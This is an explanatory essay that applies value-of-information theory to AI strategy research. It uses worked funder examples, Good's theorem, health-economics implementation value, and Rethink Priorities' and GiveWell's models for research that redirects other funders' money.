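# Decision value, persuasion value and coordination value of AI strategy research

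## How the value of information is calculated for one decision-maker

The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after seeing a study's result instead of before. Decision theorists developed the idea for a single person who commissions a study, reads it and then acts. AI strategy research doesn't match this case well, because the people who write it often hope to change what someone else does, whether another funder, an AI company or a government. Any estimate of what such research is worth still has to start from the single-person calculation.

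AI strategy research studies which goals, plans and policies would make the arrival of advanced AI go well, as distinct from technical work on the systems. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Framing AI strategy*, describes it as research to inform interventions that make AI go better. Its questions include whether slowing the development of the most capable ("frontier") systems would reduce the risk of a catastrophe or increase it by giving a less careful developer the lead. The *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, adds the questions of how the developers of powerful AI can avoid a dangerous arms race and how the benefits of advanced AI can reach most people. One example of this research is RAND's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, which sets out six archetypal strategies for the United States. The field's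 boundaries are loose, and according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, it still lacks clarity about many of its key terms and strategic questions.

Stein-Perlman also suggests that a plan produced by strategy research is good insofar as trying to implement it would, in expectation, improve important decisions. This is close to decision theory's standard for information of any kind.

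### The formula

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a choice that gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 10 with probability 0.2 has an expected value of 8 − 2 = 6. An ideal decision-maker takes whichever option has the highest expected value. When she gets new evidence, she revises her credences by Bayes' rule, which raises her credence in the hypotheses that made the evidence likely and lowers it in the others.

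Suppose someone offers her a study. If she declines it, she picks the best option by her present credences. If she accepts, she waits for the result, updates, and picks the best option by her new credences. She cannot know the result in advance, but she can work out how probable each result is and what she would do after it. Then:

value of information = expected value of the best choice made after the result − expected value of the best choice made now

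In symbols, with r for the possible results, a for the available actions and V for the payoff:

VOI = Σ_r P(r) · max_a E[V(a) | r] − max_a E[V(a)]

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which applies decision theory to the evaluation of explanations, uses the same difference and notes that the ideal agent's performance is an upper bound for anyone who sees the same signal. The formula therefore gives the value of a study to an ideal reader. A funder who skims the summary or misjudges the method's reliability will get less out of the study.

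If the study would settle the question for certain, the formula gives the expected value of perfect information. If the study could be wrong, the formula gives the expected value of imperfect information, also called the expected value of sample information because the evidence is usually a sample of observations. No study of AI strategy is perfect, but the value of perfect information is still worth computing because it is an upper limit on the value of any real study of the question. If a funder would not pay the study's price for certainty, there is no need to estimate how accurate the study is.

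### Funder A and the perfect study

Funder A has $1M and is considering one intervention, such as a campaign to slow frontier AI development. Each $1M spent on the intervention yields +10 units of value if it helps and −10 if it harms. Money A keeps yields 0. A's prior credence (before any study) that the intervention helps is 0.8.

Without a study, funding has the expected value 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. That beats 0, so A funds.

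A thinks there is a 0.8 probability that a perfect study will show that the intervention helps, in which case A will fund the intervention and get 10. If the study instead shows that the intervention harms, which has probability 0.2, A will keep the money and get 0. The expected value with the study is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Without the study it is 6, so the study is worth 8 − 6 = 2 units to A.

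All of that gain comes from the 0.2 chance that the study stops A from funding something harmful, which avoids a loss of 10 units. In the other 80% of cases, A would have made the same choice without the study, so the study adds nothing. If A had to pay for the study out of the same $1M, it would be worth at most $250,000, because the remaining $750,000 would buy 0.8 × 7.5 = 6 units in expectation, the same as funding without the study.

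The value of 2 units depends on A's credence as well as on the study. The more confident A already is, the less A gains from even a perfect study. With a credence of 0.5, the same funder would gain 5 units from it, and with a credence of 0.99, only 0.1.

### A study that is right 75% of the time

Unlike the perfect study, a more realistic one can be wrong. In this example, it gives a favourable result with probability 0.75 if the intervention helps, and an unfavourable result with probability 0.75 if the intervention harms. A knows these probabilities.

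An unfavourable result occurs if the intervention helps and the study is wrong (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20), or if the intervention harms and the study is right (0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15). Its total probability is 0.35, and it lowers A's credence that the intervention helps from 0.8 to 0.20 / 0.35 = 4/7, about 0.57. A favourable result has probability 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65 and raises that credence to 0.60 / 0.65 = 12/13, about 0.92.

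| Result | Probability | A's credence that the intervention helps | Expected value of funding | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.65 | 12/13 | 8.46 | Fund |
| Unfavourable | 0.35 | 4/7 | 1.43 | Fund |

A funds either way. The expected value with the study is 0.65 × 8.46 + 0.35 × 1.43 = 5.5 + 0.5 = 6, the same as without it, so the study is worth exactly 0.

The information has no value for A's decision because A would fund after either result. Funding beats keeping the money whenever A's credence is above 0.5, and the unfavourable result lowers it only from 0.8 to 0.57. Most people would still say that A had learned something from that result. Stanford's *Value-of-Information*, a set of teaching notes, states the rule: "There is no value-of-information if you will not change your decision."

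Let q be the probability that the study is right. After an unfavourable result, A stops funding only if 0.2q is larger than 0.8(1 − q). In this set-up, that means q must be above 0.8, which is A's level of confidence before the study. If q is 0.8 or lower, the study has no value to A, however carefully it was done. Above 0.8, its value is 10q − 8 units, which is 1 unit for a study that is right 90% of the time and 2 units for a perfect one.

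The study would no longer be worth zero if A could instead spend the $1M on a safe project worth 3 units. A would still choose the intervention today, since it is worth 6 units, but would switch after an unfavourable result, which would lower the intervention's value to 1.43. The same 75% study would then be worth about 0.55 units. The values of separate studies also don't simply add up. In the original example, suppose there are two 75% studies whose errors are independent. Each alone is worth nothing to A, but if both come out unfavourable, A's credence falls to 4/13, about 0.31, and A stops. The pair is therefore worth 0.625 units. A funder who rejects every study that could not change its decision by itself will sometimes miss a set of studies that could.

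### Why free information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker

The value was not negative in any of these cases, which follows from a theorem. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more of the evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered him in a 1967 note that proved the theorem. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reviews Good's proof and its forerunners, including a closely related argument that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931. Frank Ramsey had already reached a version of the result in a note from the 1920s, published posthumously as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

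Someone who chooses after the study can pick a different action for each result, whereas someone who chooses now must pick one action to cover them all. After the study, A can still choose to fund whatever the result, and that plan has an expected value of 6 units, the same as funding today. The best plan available to A after the study therefore has an expected value of at least 6 units.

A's example illustrates the inequality. With the perfect study, funding contributes 8 to the expected value from the case in which the intervention helps and −2 from the case in which it harms. If A chooses now, A adds these contributions and then takes the better option, which is funding at 8 − 2 = 6 rather than keeping the money at 0. If A waits for the result, A takes the better option in each case and then adds, which gives 8 + 0 = 8. With the 75% study, the contributions of funding are 5.5 and 0.5.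 Both are positive, so both orders give 6. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms discusses an example with two possible results, where the gain is zero if both results lead to the same choice or if the chooser is already certain which one will come.

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) restates the theorem for any set of choices and any signal. The paper is about markets in which buyers may inspect information before they pay for it, and it points out that these buyers will always want to inspect more as long as inspection costs nothing.

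A related result, which goes back to Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), compares one study with another. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states that every Bayesian decision-maker does at least as well with one signal as with another exactly when the second can be generated from the first by adding randomness. For example, reversing the perfect study's result at random one time in four turns it into the 75% study. So nobody, whatever their credences or stakes, should prefer the 75% study if both are free. Scrambling a study completely leaves no information, so Good's conclusion that a free study is never worse than none follows as a special case.

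Many pairs of studies cannot be ranked this way, however, because which one is better depends on who uses it. A study that detects harm half the time when it exists, and never raises a false alarm, is worth 1 unit to A. A study that proves benefit half the time when it exists, and never does so wrongly, is worth nothing to A, because A's credence falls only to 2/3 when the study fails to prove benefit. A funder with a credence of 0.2 would value the two studies the other way round.

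### What the theorem assumes

Skyrms notes that the proof assumes the study costs nothing and that running it does not spoil what it measures, as happens when Costello lights a match to make sure it is dry. The decision-maker must also expect to update correctly and then to choose well. More generally, she must regard the coming change in her beliefs as learning. A's expected credence after the 75% study is 0.65 × 12/13 + 0.35 × 4/7 = 0.8, the same as before it, as this condition requires. Ulysses fails the condition because he expects the sirens' song to stop him from believing that the rocks are dangerous, so he has good reason not to listen. A funder who expects a slick report to mislead her has a milder version of the same problem.

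Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's theorem to evidence that shifts a person's credences without making anything certain. This matters for AI strategy research because its studies seldom produce clean, certain results. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's guarantee fails under plausible decision rules for people with imprecise credences, such as a funder who will say only that her credence is between 0.4 and 0.9. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's presuppositions.

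The assumptions of Good's theorem that matter most for AI strategy research are that there is one decision-maker and that nobody else reacts to the study. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025), which reviews the theorem's conditions, credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that other people's responses to someone acquiring information can reduce welfare. A funder who reads a private memo may come close to meeting these assumptions. But rival companies and governments also read public reports on slowing AI development, and some of them will act on what they read, which can do harm as well as good.

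A study can also create value that Funder A's calculation leaves out. The 75% study is worth nothing to A because A will fund the intervention whatever the result. But another funder, with more than A's $1M to spend and more doubts about the intervention, might well change its decision on the same evidence. A's calculation therefore doesn't settle whether A should pay for the study.

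## Splitting a study's value among everyone whose choices it changes

If another funder reads the 75% study, the study's value also includes changes in that funder's choices. One way to count these changes is to let people react one group at a time.

### The four parts

We start with what every funder, company and government would have done without the study. We then let people react to it in four steps and calculate the expected value of the outcome after each.

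1. Only the sponsor, who commissioned the study, sees the result and chooses again. The gain is the study's own-decision value.
2. The actors whom the researchers meant to reach also read it. Each revises its credence about the intervention and picks its best option, but still expects everyone else to behave as it expected before. The extra gain is persuasion value.
3. The sponsor and these actors also revise what they expect of one another, until each one's choice fits what the others are doing. The extra gain is coordination value.
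4. People whom the researchers neither targeted nor charged use the study as well. The extra gain is spillover value.

If V₀ is the expected value without the study and V₁ to V₄ are the values after each step, then:

V₄ − V₀ = (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + (V₃ − V₂) + (V₄ − V₃)

The middle terms cancel, so the four parts always sum to the total. When the parts overlap, their individual sizes can depend on the order of the steps.

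Suppose a report concludes that a pause in frontier AI development would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The foundation that paid for it might move its own grants, which is step 1. An AI company might decide to pause regardless of what its rivals do, which is step 2. More plausibly, each of two companies would pause only if it expected the other to. After step 2, both may believe that a joint pause would help, but neither pauses because each still expects the other to continue. If each then learns that the other has read the report and accepts it, both may pause, and the gain counts under step 3. A parliamentary committee in a country the researchers did not have in mind might use the report later, which is step 4.

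Good's theorem says that free information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker. From the sponsor's point of view, it covers only the first of these four parts, and any of the other three can be negative.

### Funder B

Funder B has $9M and a credence of 0.3 that the intervention helps. The payoffs per $1M are the same as for A. If B funded today, it would expect 9 × (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10) = −36 units, so it doesn't fund.

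Now A commissions the 75% study and B reads it. B assigns a probability of 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 to the intervention helping and the result being favourable, and 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 to the intervention harming and the result being favourable. A favourable result raises B's credence that the intervention helps to 0.225 / 0.4 = 0.5625. This is above 0.5, so B funds the intervention and expects to gain 9 × (5.625 − 4.375) = 11.25 units. An unfavourable result lowers B's credence to 0.125, and B keeps its money.

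The study therefore changes one choice. After a favourable result, B's $9M goes to the intervention, which gains 90 units if the intervention helps and loses 90 if it harms. The value of that change depends on how probable each case is:

- By A's credence, it is 0.8 × 0.75 × 90 − 0.2 × 0.25 × 90 = 54 − 4.5 = 49.5 units.
- By B's credence, it is 0.3 × 0.75 × 90 − 0.7 × 0.25 × 90 = 20.25 − 15.75 = 4.5 units.

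The own-decision value is 0 on either credence, because A makes its grant whatever the study finds. The coordination value is also 0, because neither funder's payoff depends on what the other does. There are no other readers, so there is no spillover. All of the study's value is therefore persuasion value, which a model of A's grant alone would leave out. These figures assume that B is certain to read the report and act on it, which a real sponsor could not count on.

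### Whose credence to use

A and B agree about how accurate the study is and what B will do after each result. Their two estimates differ by a factor of eleven only because they disagree about whether the intervention helps. Someone with credence p that it helps would value the study's effect on B at 90p − 22.5 units, which is zero at a credence of 0.25 and negative below that. For example, a third person with a credence of 0.1 would value it at −13.5 units, because she thinks that a favourable result would most likely be wrong and that B would spend $9M because of it.

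The case for using A's credence is that A is deciding whether to pay for the study. If B's doubts rest on evidence that A hasn't seen, A should find out what that evidence is and update. Once A has done that, 0.8 is A's best estimate, and if A used 0.3 instead, it would be acting on a number it believes is wrong.

The trouble is that persuasion value grows with the sponsor's confidence, whereas own-decision value shrinks as the sponsor approaches certainty. With a credence of 0.99, A would gain only 0.1 units from using a perfect study to guide its own grant, but would value the 75% study's effect on B at 66.6 units. So the sponsors who are surest of their cause will always value convincing others most. If several research groups each use their own credence to value their proposals, a foundation comparing those proposals should expect all of them to look excellent.

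One reason to use B's credence is that the money is B's. The 4.5 units are what the study is worth to B as a guide to B's own decision, so by Good's theorem this figure can't be negative. Using B's credence also gives A no credit for moving B to a choice that B would think a bad bet on the evidence. But it ignores whatever A knows, so if A has good private reasons for its confidence, 4.5 is too low.

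A compromise between the two credences requires weights, and there is no obvious way to choose them. With equal weights, the average is 0.55 and the study's value is 27 units. With weights proportional to the funders' budgets, the average is 0.35 and the value is 9 units.

The most defensible rule is to use the credence of whoever will act on the estimate. A should use 0.8 to decide whether to commission the study, and a foundation choosing among proposals should use its own credence instead of the applicants'. B's figure is a useful check for A. If the study costs less than 4.5 units, A and B can agree that it is worth doing even if they disagree about the intervention.

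### The value of implementation

Health economists have a similar problem. In the United Kingdom, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost, but doctors don't always follow the advice. In *The Value of Implementation and the Value of Information*, Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2008) distinguished the loss caused by missing evidence from the loss caused by people not acting on the evidence they have. The value of implementation is the gain from getting people to act on what existing evidence implies.

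Their method is a two-by-two table. Information is either at its current level or perfect, and so is uptake, the share of eligible patients who get the treatment. Each cell contains the expected net benefit per treatment decision, which is the health gained, valued at £30,000 per year of life in full health, minus the cost. For orlistat, a drug for obesity that 50.4% of eligible patients were receiving, the figures were:

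| | Current information | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| Current uptake (50.4%) | £82 | £82 |
| Perfect uptake | £163 | £187 |

On the existing evidence, orlistat was worth £163 per patient, but only about half of the patients got it, so the health service received an average of £82 per patient. Full uptake would have added 163 − 82 = £81. Johannesen, Janzon and colleagues (2020), in *Subcategorizing the Expected Value of Perfect Implementation*, write this as (1 − uptake) × net benefit, here 0.496 × £163. Perfect information would have added a further 187 − 163 = £24, because doctors could then have avoided the drug if it turned out not to be worth its cost. Together, the two gains come to £105 per decision. Over about 83,000 patients, perfect information was worth £2.0 million and perfect uptake £6.8 million.

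The balance varies a lot from one treatment to another. Fenwick and colleagues also looked at the removal of healthy wisdom teeth. The evidence was clearly against it, but 80% of the patients in question were having it done. More research was worth practically nothing, while getting dentists to stop was worth up to £5.7 million.

We can do the same calculation for Funders A and B, but the answer depends on whose credence we use. In the table below, "full uptake" means that both funders make the choice that is best given the credence at the top of the column.

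| Units of value | By A's credence (0.8) | By B's credence (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Today: A funds, B does not | 6 | −4 |
| Full uptake, no study | 60 | 0 |
| Full uptake after a perfect study | 80 | 30 |
| Value of implementation | 54 | 4 |
| Value of perfect information | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 74 | 34 |

If we use A's credence, most of the possible gain comes from getting B to act on what is already known, but if we use B's, most of it comes from finding out whether the intervention works. On B's credence, the only implementation failure is that A is funding something it shouldn't.

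The four-part split gives the same totals for a perfect study. The study's own-decision value is 2 units and its persuasion value is 72 by A's credence, compared with 7 and 27 by B's. The four parts divide the total by whose choice changes, while Fenwick and colleagues divide it by whether evidence or action is missing.

### Whether research should get credit for changing behaviour

Fenwick and colleagues deliberately kept the two values apart. They were arguing against "payback" methods, which credit a clinical trial with the changes in medical practice it is likely to cause. They thought such changes were valuable but not the main reason for doing clinical research, and that there were other ways to change practice, of which research may not be a cost-effective one. A single figure for both effects would also not help a health service divide its money between trials and efforts to get doctors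 to follow the guidance.

This objection applies fully to Funder A. By A's credence, the study's effect on B is worth 49.5 units, but persuading B to fund today would be worth 9 × 6 = 54. Persuasion is worth 4.5 units more because an unfavourable result would leave B's money unspent, and A would still want it spent. Persuasion may also cost much less than a study. So before crediting the study with 49.5 units, A should ask whether a few meetings would have persuaded B.

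But evidence also changes behaviour, as Fenwick and colleagues accept. They assumed for simplicity that information alone has no effect on uptake, which is the only reason the two upper cells of the orlistat table are equal. When they dropped the assumption, perfect information could gain value by raising uptake, or lose it if doctors misread the results and uptake moved the wrong way. Willan and Eckermann (2010) took the idea further in *Optimal clinical trial design using value of information methods with imperfect implementation*, showing that imperfect uptake can greatly change both the best size for a trial and its expected gain. In their model, uptake depends on the probability, given the evidence, that a treatment is the best value for money.

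Heath (2021), in *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation*, gives a version of this approach that works for any study design. The value of a study is

E_X[ Σ_d m_d(X) · E(NB_d | X) ] − Σ_d m_d · E(NB_d)

where X is the study's result, NB_d is the net benefit of treatment d, m_d is the share of patients who get it now, and m_d(X) is the share who will get it after result X. In the ordinary formula, everyone gets the best treatment as soon as the result is known. Here they get whatever mixture the result actually brings about.

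The formula also works for funders, with shares of money in place of shares of patients. A and B together have $10M and now give 10% of it to the intervention. They would give 100% after a favourable result and still 10% after an unfavourable one. By A's credence, the study's value is 0.65 × 10 × 8.46 + 0.35 × 1 × 1.43 − 6 = 49.5 units, the same as before. So a well-established method in health economics already includes something very close to persuasion value. The main difference is that the share after each result depends on B's credence, while the value of that share depends on A's.

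Grimm, Dixon and Stevens (2015), in *Assessing the expected value of research*, calculated both effects for two proposed studies of a new screening test for pre-term birth. They asked experts how many adoptions of the test to expect with and without each study. One study, on how patients respond to treatment after screening, was worth £0 as information because it was not expected to change which test was best. It was still worth £2.80 per patient because the experts thought more hospitals would adopt the test once the study had been done. The 75% study is in the same situation, with the hospitals in place of Funder B.

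But the study would have recovered only about 1% of the £252 per patient lost to low uptake of the test. When Grimm and colleagues let adoption spread gradually instead of jumping to its final level, the share recovered rose to about 4%. They thought it unlikely that either study would pay for itself. Their case shows that a study can have value purely by changing what other people do, but it also supports the suspicion that research is often a weak way of doing so. Heath adds that their method ignores the strength of the evidence, because it assumes the same uptake after the study however strongly the result favours the test.

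Counting other people's reactions can also lower a study's estimated value. Andronis and Barton (2015), in *Adjusting estimates of the expected value of information for implementation*, valued a trial that would compare two chemotherapy combinations for lung cancer. On the usual assumption that every doctor switches at once to the better treatment, the trial was worth £25 million. After talking to people who commission cancer treatment, they assumed instead that the better treatment's share would rise from 50% by five percentage points a year, and the trial's value fell to £8 million. An estimate of the value of an AI policy report addressed to "governments" would be too high for the same reason if it assumed that every government would follow the recommendations.

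### Research and advocacy in AI governance

People who work on AI governance have had much the same argument. In 2025 an advocate in the United States used the websites of relevant organisations to count the equivalent of about 200 full-time AI governance researchers and 56 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. The advocate thought there should be more advocates than researchers, because policy research changes nothing until someone presents it to decision-makers, and a paper that ten advocates can use does more good than a paper with only one. On this view, the field already has more good proposals than it can present to politicians, and many of its researchers should retrain.

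The count is rough. It relies on job titles, the list of names is unpublished, and the advocate's own organisation was short of money at the time. Researchers also brief officials themselves. Assuming that they spend a tenth of their time on this and are half as effective as a professional, the advocate still got a ratio of nearly 3 to 1. But even an exact ratio would not show what one more researcher or one more advocate would achieve, and many researchers would make poor lobbyists.

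A more serious disagreement is about how much is already known. Advocates point to safety measures that experts have recommended for years but companies and governments still haven't adopted, which is the wisdom-teeth case. Critics doubt that the known measures would be enough, and some worry that early laws will lock in the wrong approach. Advocates answer that if the risk of a catastrophe is high, doing nothing is more dangerous. A and B disagree in a similar way. Talking B into funding without new evidence is worth 54 units by A's credence and −36 by B's. The 75% study has a positive value by both credences, because B funds only if the result is favourable. This is the best argument for persuading people with research, and it matters most when the persuader might be wrong.

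The choice between the two also depends on why people aren't acting. The same advocate met congressional staff who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. A conversation is enough to fix that, and another study would add nothing. Funder B, however, knows the existing evidence and still doubts the intervention. If A has no argument that B hasn't already considered, only new evidence gives B a good reason to change its mind. Johannesen and colleagues made a comparable diagnosis for a heart drug in Sweden, attributing 44% of the loss from imperfect uptake to a late start, 34% to too low a ceiling on use, and 22% to slow growth towards that ceiling. Each cause calls for a different remedy, but AI governance has no similar breakdown.

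### Gans's model of a strategist

*AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025), an economic model of strategy inside organisations, makes a similar division when it values a strategist, human or AI. The paper is a thought experiment about what would happen if an AI system, instead of a human executive, set an organisation's strategy. It has not been peer reviewed, and its assumptions about what AI systems are good at are a deliberate caricature.

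In the model, several managers each make one decision. A decision pays off if it is right in itself, and there is a further payoff for each pair of decisions that fit together. The strategist can either control a decision or merely announce a recommendation, which the manager follows with probability ρ. If the strategist's judgement is right with probability ν_S and the manager's with probability ν_P, the decision after an announcement is right with probability

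ρν_S + (1 − ρ)ν_P

so the announcement changes the probability by ρ(ν_S − ν_P). For example, if the strategist is right 90% of the time, the manager 60%, and the manager follows half of the recommendations, the probability rises from 0.6 to 0.75. With control it would rise to 0.9. As Gans notes, control adds most where agreement is low and the gap in confidence is large.

Gans calls the improvement in individual decisions the "decision quality effect" ("expertise effect" in another version of the abstract) and the improvement in how those decisions fit together the "coordination effect". The coordination effect corresponds to coordination value. The decision quality effect combines own-decision value and persuasion value, since it covers both the decisions the strategist controls and those managers make on the strategist's advice. Nothing in the model corresponds to spillover value, because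 everyone in it belongs to the organisation.

The model is less helpful for deciding whose credence to use. Gans allows people with the same information to disagree (economists call this "differing priors"), which describes A and B well. But ν stands both for how confident a person is and for how often that person is right, which is the point A and B dispute. The model also fixes the probability ρ in advance, whereas B's response depends on what the study finds. Finally, Gans assumes that managers who want to coordinate their decisions will succeed, which is a much safer assumption inside one firm than between rival AI companies.

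Gans builds on work by the economist Eric van den Steen, who found that strategies are more effective when they come from someone who controls the key decisions, because others doubt that an outsider's plan will be carried out. Most AI strategy researchers are outsiders who control none of the decisions they write about, so in Gans's terms their influence on those decisions depends entirely on ρ.

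## Valuing research that redirects other funders' money

Funder A's study gains the full 49.5 units through Funder B only if B is certain to act. Rethink Priorities, which advises funders, has published a model of persuasion value built for global health and animal welfare. It estimates the value of a report that might lead a funder to move money to a better programme.

The model measures benefits in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death, so averting one is roughly the same as giving someone an extra year of healthy life.

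### The formula

As one formula, the expected number of DALYs that a report averts is

D = f · r · a · M · (1/c₁ − 1/c₀) · (2d − 1) · Y

and the research costs K/D per DALY. The right-hand column below contains the values from one of Rethink Priorities' examples.

| Input | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a funder to work with | f | 1 |
| Chance that the report recommends a change | r | 0.9 |
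| Chance that the funder acts on the recommendation | a | 0.3 |
| Money that the report could influence, per year | M | $1M |
| Cost per DALY of what the funder supports now | c₀ | $1,000 |
| Cost per DALY of what the report recommends | c₁ | $100 |
| Chance that the recommended programme really is better | d | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual years | Y | 1 |
| Cost of the project | K | about $115,000 |

The term 2d − 1 assumes that a mistaken recommendation loses as much as a correct one gains, so a 99% chance of being right counts as 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Counterfactual years are the number of years the change would have been delayed without the study. If the funder would have found the better programme a year later anyway, the study gets credit for one year.

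The project takes 2.5 staff eight weeks, or 0.385 staff-years, and finding the funder takes another 0.25 staff-years. At $181,000 per staff-year, that costs $114,865. The funder's $1M now averts 1,000 DALYs a year and would avert 10,000 in the recommended programme, a gain of 9,000. The chance that the report recommends a change and the funder makes it is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the expected gain is 2,430 DALYs, or 2,381 after accounting for the small chance of a wrong recommendation. The research therefore costs about $48 per DALY. Rethink Priorities gives about $50 because its totals include a further discount of about 5%, which would fit a 95% chance of finding the funder.

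For comparison, it puts the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective giving opportunities in global health, at $50 to $100 per DALY. So a report that changes nothing 73% of the time could still do at least as much good as giving the $115,000 to one of those charities. This surprising result depends heavily on two guesses.

### The chance of acting and the counterfactual years

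The 30% chance that the funder acts is a guess. If it were 10%, the research would cost $145 per DALY averted, more than any of the charities in the comparison. The research would be as cost-effective as a charity that averts a DALY for $100 if the chance were about 14%, and one that does so for $50 if it were about 29%. Rethink Priorities names this chance as one of the most important and least certain inputs. Researchers have measured how often policymakers act on evidence, but how often a particular funder has acted on earlier reports would be a better guide.

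A funder may also act on only part of a report. *Nuanced Models for the Influence of Information* warns against assuming that information either settles a decision or has no influence, and compares information to one more voice in the room. The formula still works if we read *a* as the expected share of the money that moves. Moving $300,000 for certain is worth the same in expectation as a 30% chance of moving $1M.

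Research also tends to be less likely to produce a recommendation when the funder is more likely to act on one, because a funder who listens to researchers has probably made the obvious improvements already. In one of the animal welfare examples, the funder has a 95–99% chance of following a recommendation, but the report has only a 20–40% chance of containing one. Multiplying the midpoints gives 0.29, almost the same as the 0.27 above.

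The other guess is that the research brings the funder's change forward by one year. The value of the research is proportional to the number of years, so the cost per DALY doubles to $96 with half a year and falls below $10 with five. Rethink Priorities thinks either could be right, depending on the funder, and that even a funder's own account of what it would otherwise have done is not fully reliable. It also suggests that the delays may vary widely, with many changes likely to happen within a year or two anyway and a few not for 10 or 20 years. If nine reports in ten bring a change forward by one year and the tenth by 20, the average is 2.9 years. Most of the value then comes from the tenth report, which nobody can identify in advance.

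GiveWell uses a similar calculation for trials that will inform its own grants. In *How does research affect philanthropy?*, Brown gives an example in which a $2M study has a 30% chance of moving $10M a year for ten years from a programme 10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers to one 11 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. After discounting later years, the study would be 12 times as cost-effective as cash, slightly better than spending the $2M on the existing programme. If it were credited with only one year of the improvement, it would be 1.5 times as cost-effective as cash and a poor use of the money. Brown credits the study for the full ten years GiveWell would fund the programme, which is right only if nobody else would have produced the evidence in that time.

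This is a calculation of own-decision value, so GiveWell doesn't have to guess whether someone else will listen. Its studies have also changed its grants. Brown reports that a $4M trial of cash incentives for vaccination in Nigeria led to more than $100M in further grants. GiveWell also contributed $250,000 to a trial of a seasonal migration programme. The results were disappointing, and without them GiveWell would probably have directed $5M a year to the programme. But the amount of money a study moves is a poor measure of its value. In Brown's example, the study could influence $100M, but each dollar would do only 10% more good than before.

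### Should researchers work with inefficient funders?

Rethink Priorities draws another conclusion from its model: moving an inefficient funder to a programme that is still only middling can do more good than working with a very efficient one. The reason is that the benefit depends on 1/c₁ − 1/c₀, the extra DALYs averted per dollar. Here are some possible moves:

| Change in cost per DALY | Extra DALYs averted per $1M |
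|---|---|
| $20,000 to $250 | 3,950 |
| $1,000 to $500 | 1,000 |
| $100 to $90 | 1,111 |
| $100 to $50 | 10,000 |

Moving the first funder to $250 per DALY does 3.6 times as much good as moving the efficient funder from $100 to $90, even though $250 is much worse than where the efficient funder started. So the claim can be true, but it isn't true of small improvements. Halving the cost from $1,000 to $500 does slightly less good than cutting it from $100 to $90, and if the efficient funder could also halve its cost, to $50, that would do ten times as much good as the cut from $1,000 to $500.

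The animal welfare figures supporting the claim have the same feature. They compare a move from $20 to $10 per DALY, for which the research costs about $1.64 per DALY averted, with a move from $6 to $5, for which it costs $2.46. The research is more cost-effective for the less efficient funder because that funder halves its cost per DALY, while the other cuts its cost by a sixth. This difference may be realistic because, as Rethink Priorities notes, better options get harder to find as a funder improves. However, some funders are inefficient because they don't respond to evidence, or because legal or institutional rules tie their money to a particular disease. In the table, the move from $20,000 to $250 loses its advantage over the move from $100 to $90 if the first funder is less than 28% as likely as the second to act on the research.

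### What the model leaves out

The model values each report separately, but returns fall as researchers use up the best questions. Suppose a second report could only move the funder in the worked example from $100 to $80 per DALY. The gain would be 2,500 DALYs instead of 9,000. If researchers spent no time finding the funder and the chances of success stayed the same, the research would still cost about $105 per DALY.

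Funders also incur costs when they switch, such as final grants to the organisations they leave and new staff for the programmes they join. For a large funder, c₁ should be the cost of the next DALY, which may be higher than the average. GiveWell (2021) gives the example of a malaria charity that can save lives for $5,000 each with its first $1M, but for $8,000 each with the next $2M because it has to move to areas with less malaria.

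A more basic limit is that the model suits only research that compares the cost-effectiveness of programmes. It can't easily value a report on how neglected fungal diseases are, or on how much weight to give future benefits. As a pessimistic workaround, Rethink Priorities suggests counting such reports as worth nothing and adding their costs to those of the reports that fit. If half of an organisation's projects fitted and all cost the same, the $48 in the worked example would become $96. Much AI strategy research wouldn't fit, because questions such as whether slowing frontier AI development reduces risk come before any comparison of costs.

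Finally, the model assumes that one funder's actions don't affect what the others do. Rethink Priorities says this is false.

### How GiveWell adjusts for other funders

GiveWell has worked on this last problem for years because it affects ordinary grants as well as research. A grant can draw in money from others, which GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) calls "leverage", or displace money that others would have given, which it calls "funging" (from "fungibility").

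GiveWell explains its method with an imaginary charity that spends $5,000 on pills, which causes a government to spend another $5,000 on handing them out. The pills save 1,000 lives, but the government's money would otherwise have saved 250. If everyone's costs count equally, saving a life costs $10. GiveWell now counts only the charity's $5,000 as a cost and subtracts the 250 lives from the benefit, which gives $5,000 / 750, or about $6.67 per life. In 2017 this method made one deworming charity look twice as cost-effective as it did when all costs counted equally, because governments and drug companies bore much of the cost. A charity that distributes bednets looked 20% less cost-effective, because other funders would have paid for some of its nets.

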